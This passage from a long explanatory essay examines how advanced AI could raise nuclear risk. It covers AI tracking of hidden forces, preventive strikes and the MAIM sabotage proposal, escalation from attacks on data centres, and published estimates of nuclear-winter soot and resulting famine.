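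### Actual and perceived vulnerability

The technical evidence favours the sceptics for now, especially on submarines. But Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system could be destabilising even if it didn't work, as long as others believed it did. They think a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works fully.

Russia may already have reacted in this way. Around 2000 it planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. It has since developed a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, apparently because its leaders feared that the United States would learn to find the mobile missiles. The Sarmat would probably not survive a first strike without protection, so relying on it increases the pressure to launch early in a crisis. This is Geist and Lohn's interpretation of Russian motives. Fear of American missile defence probably played a part too.

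In the earlier model of war by mistake, the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch (*q*) rises if leaders believe their hidden forces are exposed, even if they are wrong. Leaders can dismiss a doubtful alarm if they trust their submarines to survive an attack, but they may not dare to if they think an enemy has found the submarines.

An attacker could also overestimate how many weapons it has found. Suppose a president believes that software has located 90% of an enemy's launchers when it has located only 25%. If the president attacks, most of the launchers will survive, and the enemy can use them to retaliate. Secrecy makes this error more likely, because a state that hides its best decoys until a war also hides the evidence that its forces would survive an attack.

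Better hiding makes nuclear forces less vulnerable, but it may not calm fears of an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to be careful about describing advanced AI as a wonder weapon. Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike away from the areas where mobile launchers operate. States could check where such weapons are based much more easily than they could check how well a rival's software recognises a mobile launcher.

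## Preventive strikes over AI dominance

Hidden submarines protect a state from the weapons its rivals have now, but they are less reassuring if a rival may soon build AI that could find them or win wars in some other way. A state that expects this might attack the rival's AI project before it is finished. This would be a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger when the rival is not about to attack.

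The argument that such strikes could cause a nuclear war has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could give one state lasting dominance over the others.
2. Rivals would see this coming in time to act.
3. They could not trust the leading state's promises of restraint.
4. Striking would look better to them than waiting.
5. The strike could lead to a nuclear exchange.

All five could be true even if every AI system worked exactly as its makers intended.

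### Promises that nobody can enforce

War is wasteful, because two states could in principle agree on the outcome they expect and avoid the losses of fighting. In 1995 James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could defeat hidden nuclear forces, explained why rational states might fight anyway. One of his reasons is the commitment problem. A state growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed that this problem leads to war when power shifts quickly and by a large amount compared with the losses from fighting.

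In an invented example, two states are dividing something worth 100 this decade and another 100 next decade. A war would permanently settle who owns it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance next decade.

- If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
- If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the full 100 this decade. Next decade the rising state need only match what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110.

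The declining state therefore attacks. The rising state can expect only 50 from war, so both states would prefer a peaceful split that gave the declining state 140 and the rising state 60. But that split would require the rising state to hand over 40 next decade, when it would have no reason to give up more than 10. If the declining state still had a 50% chance of winning next decade, waiting would be worth up to 140 to it, and it would keep the peace.

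Superintelligent AI could be an extreme case, because the weaker side might have almost no chance of winning later. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such AI only for peaceful purposes.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers a technical way to make the promise binding. American developers could build in a rule that their AI must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to create a successor without the rule. But the United States may not want to accept such a strict limit. Delaney also points out that a dominant United States might leave China alone, since a confrontation would disrupt trade and divert resources from growth. That is plausible, but China's leaders would risk their government's survival by relying on it.

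### How decisive a lead would be

Hendrycks and Khoja expect dominance to come through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Each generation would design the next, and a lead of a few months could grow too large for a rival to close. The leading state could then develop new weapons faster than others could copy or counter them.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such a gap would open. They estimate that China was only about six months behind in 2025 and think progress is steady enough for others to follow. They also argue that Chinese spies could probably steal a leading model, and that a state could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep its ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would turn even a short delay into a large difference in power.

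Fearon doubts the military premise in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on its army, economy and allies. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't change that.

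Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A new weapon would also need factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. He concludes that getting to advanced AI first is unlikely to bring a military advantage that would justify an attack.

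But a mistaken fear of a rival's dominance could still prompt a strike, as Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same collection. Sarah Kreps thinks miscalculation is most likely during a long period when nobody knows how far each side has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's remedy also needs openness, but fierce competition gives both sides a reason to hide their progress.

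Leaders who don't believe AI could give a rival dominance have no reason to strike over it, even if they are wrong. Delaney suggests that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders share that doubt, they may do nothing until it is too late to prevent a rival's dominance.

### When a strike looks worthwhile

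A simple inequality describes the choice. A state has a reason to strike if

*s × d × L > C*

Here *d* is the chance that the rival gains dominance if nobody stops it, *s* is the chance that the strike prevents this, *L* is the loss from being dominated, and *C* is the expected loss from striking, including from retaliation.

Suppose *L* is 100, *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4, so the expected benefit is 20. Sabotage that brings a loss of 5 is attractive because the net gain is 15. If nuclear retaliation would bring a loss of 100, an attack with a 30% chance of provoking it is unattractive, because the expected loss of at least 30 exceeds the benefit.

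A strike that passes this test may still not be the best option. If bombing had an 80% chance of success, its benefit would be 40 and its net gain 10, which is still less than the gain from sabotage. Theft might be better than either. If stealing the rival's model cost 1 and halved *d* to 0.25, it would bring a net gain of 24. It would also halve the benefit of any later strike.

Fear could reverse this ranking. At *d* = 0.9, the attack with a 40% chance of success has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 30. A leader who thought foreign domination was twice as bad as nuclear retaliation would set *L* at 200, and the benefit would then exceed the cost even at *d* = 0.5. The target can't observe the leader's estimates, so it may not know how close it is to being attacked.

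In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This may be because a state that already had AGI would expect it to weaken retaliation, which would lower *C*.

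### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by one another and threaten to disrupt any project that looked like a bid for dominance, so that nobody would expect such a bid to succeed.

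The threats form a ladder:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | spying on a project to learn how far it has got |
| Covert sabotage | corrupting a training run, cutting cables |
| Open cyberattack | disabling a data centre |
| Physical attack | striking data centres or their power supply with missiles |
| Wider hostilities | attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Starting with milder measures gives the target a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other in retaliation, but MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which aims to stop the programme itself. They call this preemption, but it is closer to prevention, because training an AI model is not an attack.

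Critics point out that nobody knows exactly what would trigger sabotage. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as the red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react, and that the research might move too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence.

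They add that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

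Rivals also have to be able to detect the AI projects they want to deter. Wildeford and Delaney worry that underground data centres and training spread across many sites would be hard to detect. A foreign government may struggle to assess even a project in plain view. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

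Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced AI projects are hard to hide because they need billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most AI companies have poor security. This is a good argument for now, but it may not hold if training becomes much cheaper. A government could hide a project that cost only a few million dollars. A reader who commented on Delaney's essay calculated that if training became three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $4 million five years later.

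The victim of an attack may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that anonymous sabotage can still deter, because it sets the project back no matter who did it. But the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

MIRI sees the lack of clear red lines that rivals can monitor as MAIM's main flaw, and it also doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one made before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them. War games are limited evidence, but if sabotage only delays a project, states may have to threaten things other than AI to make anyone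 stop, and such threats are more likely to lead to war.

The critics at MIRI don't oppose force in principle. Their essay begins with a 2023 article in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on advanced AI development that governments would enforce by airstrike if necessary. The critics prefer red lines around chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor but would delay many of AI's benefits.

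In the RAND essay "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage", Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state threatened with a preventive strike on its AI programme has little reason to stop, because it loses the programme whether it gives in or is attacked. They also warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to strike too early.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger of early strikes, and that agreed steps and better information would reduce it. They add that even a state determined to keep racing would have to divert money from research to defence, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They are right that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even without MAIM. But nobody has shown that openly accepting sabotage would make missile strikes rarer, and it might make them more common by getting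 governments used to attacking each other's projects.

The two camps give opposite advice on protecting data centres. MAIM's supporters warn against hardening them in ways that rivals might see as a bid for dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the whole AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes combining mutual restraint with resilience.

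In the inequality, protection that halves *s* from 0.4 to 0.2 halves the benefit of a strike from 20 to 10. If the protection also raises a rival's estimate of *d* from 0.5 to 0.9, the benefit rises to 18. A rival might also strike before the protection is complete, or switch to more powerful weapons that can defeat it. Resilience is therefore safest when it is built before anyone thinks that dominance is close.

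### Earlier chances to strike

States have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. President Truman's government disowned the speech. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but by early 1955 official policy ruled out preventive war.

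During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, although its army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The United States still didn't attack. This is evidence against a preventive strike by a state that leads in AI, the kind that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely.

The United States and the Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would support action to stop China from getting the bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, during border fighting with China, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react if they struck Chinese nuclear sites, but they never did. Governments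 seem to consider preventive strikes much more often than they carry them out.

Israel carried out a preventive strike on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. After the raid, Iraq expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Physical strikes are therefore not especially rare when the target is weak.

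Nine other states built nuclear weapons after the United States, counting South Africa, which later gave them up. No preventive attack stopped any of them, but this is partly circular, since a successful attack would have kept a state off the list. Stronger evidence is that Iraq, Syria and Iran all lacked nuclear weapons when attackers bombed their programmes. No state has made a peacetime preventive strike on a rival that already had nuclear weapons.

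The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so the American and Soviet decisions not to strike are better guides than Osirak. They suggest that physical attacks on either country's data centres are unlikely, while covert sabotage like Stuxnet is much more plausible. But the comparison is imperfect, because a state that let its rival get the bomb could still protect itself with its own nuclear weapons. If leaders believed that AI would take away that protection, they would see a larger loss from waiting than Truman or Johnson did.

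### How an attack on a data centre could become nuclear

Delaney estimates the chances of a confrontation, assuming that the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

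The more important case for nuclear risk is that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. By Delaney's estimates, the probability of this is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. The chance that it leads to nuclear war is lower, because the attacks might be purely digital and the United States might carry on behind better defences. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney treats them as largely independent. The reader who commented on his essay put the chance of low-level sabotage at about 95%, but of direct strikes at only about 20%.

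A missile attack is the clearest way a preventive strike could lead to nuclear war. Delaney notes that China seems to have no long-range missile it could fire at the United States that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear. Early-warning systems would detect the launch but not what the missiles carried. A president who assumed they were nuclear might retaliate before they landed. A second sensor might expose a false alarm, but in this case it would confirm the launch without revealing that the warheads were non-nuclear.

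A cyberattack is less likely to look like the start of a nuclear war, but its damage could spread. Malware aimed at a data centre's power supply might shut down the surrounding grid, cutting power to hospitals and military bases. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A data centre may also run military software, so the victim could mistake an attempt to slow AI research for the start of a larger war.

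The two sides could also escalate step by step. Suppose China damages an American data centre, the United States destroys one in China, and China replies with a strike on an airbase. Neither government planned a war, but each now has more reason not to give in, and Fearon's auction begins.

In the most extreme version, the attack is nuclear from the start. A few warheads exploding high above the United States could damage electronics and power grids across the continent and, in Delaney's view, set AI back by years. He thinks each more extreme version is much less likely than the one before it.

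But the rarer steps may account for most of the nuclear risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious cyber campaign has a 60% chance of happening in the next decade and, if it happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to nuclear war. The risk is then 0.06%. If missile strikes on data centres have only a 2% chance of happening but a 1 in 10 chance of leading to nuclear war, they add 0.2%, more than three times as much.

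These routes add less to the risk of famine than to the risk of nuclear war. A nuclear strike on a remote data centre would not burn a city, nor would a warhead detonated high in the atmosphere. Such a war would block sunlight only if it spread to cities. The chance that a war burns enough cities (factor *c* in the chain) should therefore be lower for a war that begins with these limited strikes than for one that begins with massive retaliation to a false alarm.

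Some data centres are near cities, including a large cluster in the suburbs of northern Virginia, near Washington. Delaney suggests that if governments accept mutual sabotage, they should build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. High-altitude nuclear explosions could still threaten food supplies by cutting power to farms and factories, even if they didn't reduce sunlight.

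### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the name, but a Chinese statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

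The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Shenzhen summit, which produced a promise to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks.

The incident channel could help most in the first hours after an attack. If a data centre failed, American officials could ask whether China was responsible, and China could deny it or say that the damage had spread further than it intended. The Americans would have to decide whether to believe the answer, but they would have it before choosing how to respond. Each side could also use the dialogue to say which AI projects it would consider intolerable.

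Neither government can make a binding promise of restraint unless each can check what the other is building. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that this is hard because civilian and military AI often look the same, so thorough inspections would expose economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware. This would help a government tell a weapon from a commercial product, but not judge whether a rival was about to become dominant through commercial research.

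## How much sunlight and food a nuclear war would remove

The effect of a nuclear war on food depends on how many warheads explode, how many of them set cities on fire, and how high the smoke rises. A war that started in any of the ways described so far could still leave most of the world's harvests intact.

### From warheads to soot

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away. The blast wave then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and wrecking buildings, although it can also blow out flames and bury fuel under rubble.

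The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered from the country's main scientific advisory body, estimates the soot from such fires by multiplying four quantities. A fifth, the share that reaches the stratosphere, gives the figure that matters for the climate:

*soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel burned × soot per kilogram burned × share lifted*

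Researchers disagree about nearly all of these. The table applies low and high values to the same war, in which 100 small warheads each burn about 12 square kilometres, the area that burned in Hiroshima. The shares lifted are invented, but the other values fall within the range that published studies use.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 1,200 km² | 1,200 km² |
| Fuel | 10 kg/m² | 160 kg/m² |
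| Share of fuel burned | 50% | 100% |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 8 g | 20 g |
| Share lifted to the stratosphere | 10% | 80% |
| **Soot in the stratosphere** | **0.005 Tg** | **3.1 Tg** |

The results differ by a factor of 640 for the same warheads. The high values tend to occur together, because a fire with more fuel burns hotter and sends its smoke higher. Doubling a city's fuel can therefore more than double the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

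The most dangerous kind of fire is a firestorm, in which many fires merge under a single column of rising air. The column draws in wind from every side, which stops the fire from spreading but makes it burn nearly everything inside. According to a common rule, a firestorm needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings on fire at once, little wind, and an area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel minimum comes from an estimate for Hiroshima of about 39 kg per square metre. Hamburg, where bombing caused a firestorm in 1943, had about 156. Nagasaki's fire covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because hills blocked some of the heat and there was less to burn.

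How high smoke rises matters because rain clears most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week, while smoke in the stratosphere can stay for years. Smoke can keep rising after it leaves the fire, because sunlight warms the dark soot, which heats the air around it. The National Academies note that smoke from Australian wildfires climbed from 14 to 30 km this way between January and March 2020. But the world's wildfires emit roughly 2 to 4 Tg of soot every year without causing a nuclear winter, because little of it reaches the stratosphere.

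### Less light, warmth and rain

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues published the most detailed estimate of how soot would affect the food supply. They simulated the climate with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, and used the results to run crop and fishery models.

With 5 Tg of soot, the world's farmland loses about 5% of its sunlight and cools by up to 1.5 °C. With 150 Tg, it loses more than two-thirds of its sunlight and cools by up to 14.8 °C. For comparison, the global average temperature during the last ice age was about 5 °C colder than today. The cold is worst in the first two years and lasts for more than ten. Rainfall also declines, especially in regions that depend on summer monsoons.

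Calories from staple crops fall by 7% over the first five years in the 5 Tg case, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years in the 150 Tg case. Even a 7% drop would be larger than any since records began in 1961. The sea is less affected because water holds its heat for longer, but wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

### How many people would lack food

Xia's first five scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, warheads hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. Yields are in kilotons (kt), and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kt.

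| Soot | Warheads on cities | Yield of each | Direct deaths | Change in food calories, year 2 | People without food, end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
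| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The last two columns assume that people eat half the grain now fed to animals, which is why the food supply rises in the smallest war. The last column also assumes that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives everyone else nothing. The model uses the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion.

The most important assumption is that all international trade in food stops. In the same model, ending trade would leave about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food even with no war and normal harvests. The 255 million in the smallest scenario is therefore due more to the end of trade than to the soot.

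If countries instead shared all food equally, households wasted none and no crops were fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. The 150 Tg case is the only one in which there would be too little food however well governments shared it. Perfect sharing and a complete end to trade are both very unlikely, and the number of people who starved in a smaller war would depend heavily on which the world came closer to.

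Other assumptions make the estimates too high. Farmers in the model keep planting the same crops in the same places, and nobody builds greenhouses or produces resilient food. The model also counts people killed in the war among those who need to eat. But it leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators, extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make the famine worse.

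Much of the harm falls on countries that took no part in the war. In the 27 Tg war between India and Pakistan, the food supply drops by 81% in Russia and 60% in China, but rises by 3% in India and 22% in Pakistan. Both warring countries are warm enough that the cooling harms them less, although the model doesn't include how bombing would disrupt their farms. With 150 Tg, the food supply falls by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China. Australia does much better because its wheat tolerates the cooling, but it might receive many refugees.

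All of these numbers come from one climate model and one crop model. Six other crop models, tested with 5 Tg of soot, gave somewhat larger losses on average, so the choice of crop model probably doesn't exaggerate the damage from a small war. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a newer project, ANFOSa, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The project is part of an international crop-modelling initiative and will use an ensemble of models to project food shortages after a nuclear war. The results should show how much the estimates depend on the crop model, but not how much soot a war would produce.

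### The Los Alamos dispute

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the fire after a nuclear explosion in a city, including how it spread and how high its smoke rose, which earlier studies had mostly assumed. The team applied the result to a war between India and Pakistan with 100 detonations and found that it would probably not cool the climate much.

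They assumed, very pessimistically, that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, although real fires turn most of it into carbon dioxide. Even so, the 100 fires produced only 3.69 Tg of soot in the version without rubble, which burned most fiercely, and much of that soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to last. With a realistic 8 to 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, the total would be 0.03 to 0.07 Tg. The National Academies conclude that the effect on the climate would then be negligible.

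Alan Robock and Owen Toon, two leading researchers on nuclear winter, and their colleagues disputed the result in a published comment, and the Los Alamos team replied in 2019. Robock and Toon also co-authored Xia's study, and its famine estimates depend on their being right about the fires.

The soot estimates differ mostly in how much fuel burns. Toon and colleagues estimate that a city contains about 11 tonnes of fuel per person. They assume that a firestorm burns all the fuel in the area where the explosion starts fires, and that an ordinary large fire burns half of it. At their rate of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, producing 5 Tg of soot takes about 250 Tg of fuel. The fires in the Los Alamos simulation burned only about 3.7 Tg of fuel, nearly 70 times less.

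Reisner's team used a figure of about 10 kg of fuel per square metre, a quarter of the roughly 40 kg a firestorm needs, and argued that Indian and Pakistani cities contain too much concrete to burn as Hiroshima did. That figure may be too low for the densest districts. A survey of homes in Kanpur, India, in the early 1990s found an average of 30 kg per square metre of floor. If buildings with that much fuel covered half the ground, there would be 45 kg per square metre of ground if they had three storeys, just enough for a firestorm, but only 15 kg if they had one.

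A 2020 study by Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, supports the view that the outcome depends on fuel. In their simulations of fires with 10 kg of fuel per square metre, the smoke stayed in the lower and middle atmosphere, where rain soon removed it, and the climate hardly changed. With 160 kg, close to Hamburg's level, much more smoke rose high enough to cool the planet. Each camp could therefore be right about cities with the amount of fuel it assumes.

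The assumptions behind the larger soot estimates also have weaknesses. Most climate studies assume that every detonation starts a firestorm or similar mass fire. The National Academies call this unlikely, and Nagasaki is a counterexample. Toon's figure of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel is more than 2.6 times the average measured in burning buildings. However, oil burning at sea produced about 40 to 50 grams, so a city with large fuel depots could produce more soot than its houses alone would suggest.

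Ross attributes much of the dispute to where the scientists work. Those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly warned of severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the weapons physicist Edward Teller split the same way in the 1980s. Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker by burning enough enemy cities to cool the planet. That would make a threat to strike first less credible, and Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in denying it. Their interest is a reason to check their work carefully, but it isn't evidence about how much fuel there is in Karachi. Wagman's results, which also came from a weapons laboratory, support severe cooling if there is enough fuel.

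### What the National Academies left open

The National Academies found that uncertainty accumulates from one stage to the next and is greatest at two of them, the fires and the reactions of people and economies. They didn't run their own models, estimate the consequences of particular wars or take a side in the dispute. Their main recommendation was that several research groups run different models on the same wars and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

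Ross notes that the studies they reviewed largely agree that if a lot of soot reached the upper atmosphere, it would cool the whole planet substantially. The main doubt is whether that much soot would get there.

The committee presented its findings in June 2025 and asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is good advice because Xia's 150 Tg scenario uses 4,400 warheads on cities, more than the roughly 4,000 that all nuclear states had deployed in January 2026, so both sides would have to deploy more weapons first. A United Nations panel will publish an assessment in 2027, the first UN study of the question since 1988.

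### Soot from wars that AI might cause

A given amount of soot has the same effect whether the war began with a false alarm, a forged video or an attack on a data centre. The trigger matters only because it influences how many weapons the two sides use and where they aim them.

The National Academies propose four war scenarios for researchers to model. In all of them, most warheads hit military targets, and most of those targets are outside cities. Even in the largest war, only 400 of the 2,000 warheads explode in or near urban areas. In the regional war, between India and Pakistan, 20 of 150 do. In Xia's scenario for a war between the same two countries, at least 100 warheads hit cities.

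Xia's scenarios imply between 0.034 and 0.148 Tg of soot for each warhead used on a city. The table multiplies this range by the number of warheads used on cities in several wars. These figures are rough because the densest cities burn first, so soot doesn't grow in proportion to the number of warheads. They also depend on the disputed assumptions about fire.

| War | Warheads in or near cities | Soot |
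|---|---|---|
| Explosions at remote data centres or high in the atmosphere | 0 | almost none |
| Strikes on 400 missile silos | 0 | 0.01–0.06 Tg |
| Ten cities hit before leaders stop | 10 | 0.3–1.5 Tg |
| India and Pakistan, mostly military targets | 20 | 0.7–3 Tg |
| United States and China, mostly military targets | 180 | 6–27 Tg |
| United States and Russia, mostly military targets | 400 | 14–59 Tg |
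| Xia's largest war | 4,400 | 150 Tg |

The figure for silos comes from a separate calculation, which assumes that each of 400 silos becomes the centre of a fire covering 100 square kilometres. Grassland has only about half a kilogram of fuel per square metre and produces about half a gram of soot per kilogram burned, so the fires would make about 0.01 Tg of soot in total. If the silos were in northern forest, the total would be about 0.06 Tg. In either case, not all of the soot would reach the stratosphere. Canada's forest fires of 2017 and Australia's of 2019–20 each sent up between 0.006 and 0.02 Tg without harming the world's harvests.

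A war that began with a false alarm could match very different rows of the table. If a president ordered strikes only on enemy silos and the enemy replied in kind, there would be almost no soot. But a president who believed hundreds of warheads were coming might order a much larger attack, and the other side would then retaliate against a real attack. The danger of a large war is greatest between the United States and Russia, which have nearly all the missiles on high alert and the most additional warheads to use afterwards.

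**Bad advice or forged evidence** could lead to a single nuclear strike on a battlefield, which would have no noticeable effect on the global climate. The crisis would have to escalate to strikes on dozens or hundreds of cities to cause a famine through lost sunlight. Payne's simulated crises included such escalation, but all-out nuclear war was much rarer than limited nuclear use.

An attack on hidden nuclear forces might produce little smoke, since its targets would be submarines at sea and trucks carrying missiles in the countryside. The retaliation could produce far more. If one submarine escaped with 200 warheads and fired them all at cities, the table's method gives between 7 and 30 Tg of smoke.

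**A strike on an AI project.** This would cause a famine through lost sunlight only if the war then spread to cities.

The most likely route to nuclear war may therefore not be the most likely route to famine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes two limited nuclear wars for every one that begins with massive retaliation to a false alarm. If a tenth of the limited wars and half of the others spread to enough cities to cause famine, the limited wars would cause 0.2 famines for every 0.5 caused by the others. False alarms would then be the greater famine risk, even though they start fewer wars.

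### If there is no nuclear winter

Even if Reisner's team is right that the smoke would soon wash out, the war could still cause a famine, because modern farming depends on imported goods.

Lost trade is the clearest example of how a nuclear war could cause hunger without blocking sunlight. The United States and Russia are major food exporters, and a war between them would kill people and destroy ports and railways. Other governments might then ban food exports to protect their own people. Xia's team finds that countries in Africa and the Middle East would suffer most from an end to trade. Without trade, 350 million people would lack food even if the sky stayed clear.

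Farmers far from the fighting could also run short of diesel, fertiliser, pesticides and spare parts. The National Academies warn that damage can spread through supply chains, banks and communication networks to countries that no warhead hit, and that panic and hoarding could make shortages worse. They don't estimate how many people would die.

Foods designed for a world with little sunlight would do little to relieve these shortages, because wheat and rice would still grow and farmers would mainly need fuel and fertiliser.

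## Which foods could be produced with little sunlight

If soot ruined ordinary harvests, survivors would first live on existing food. Meanwhile, they would have to build up food production that tolerates cold and dim light or needs no light at all.

### Stocks, livestock and diverted grain

About 36% of the calories in the world's crops go to animals, 9% to biofuel and other uses, and 55% to people. Chickens need about 8 calories of feed for each calorie of food they yield, and cattle need more than 30. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that if people ate all the crops, the food supply in a normal year would rise by about 70%, enough to feed four billion more people.

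After a nuclear war, diverting crops to human food would help most at the start, while silos still hold grain from earlier harvests. Later, it could provide only a share of whatever the fields produce. If the harvest falls by 85%, the 45 calories that people could divert shrink to fewer than 7. In 2022 the United States turned enough maize into ethanol to meet the calorie needs of 600 million people, yet biofuels there supply only about 5% as much energy as petroleum fuels. Many biofuel laws require a fixed volume even after a bad harvest, so governments would have to suspend them.

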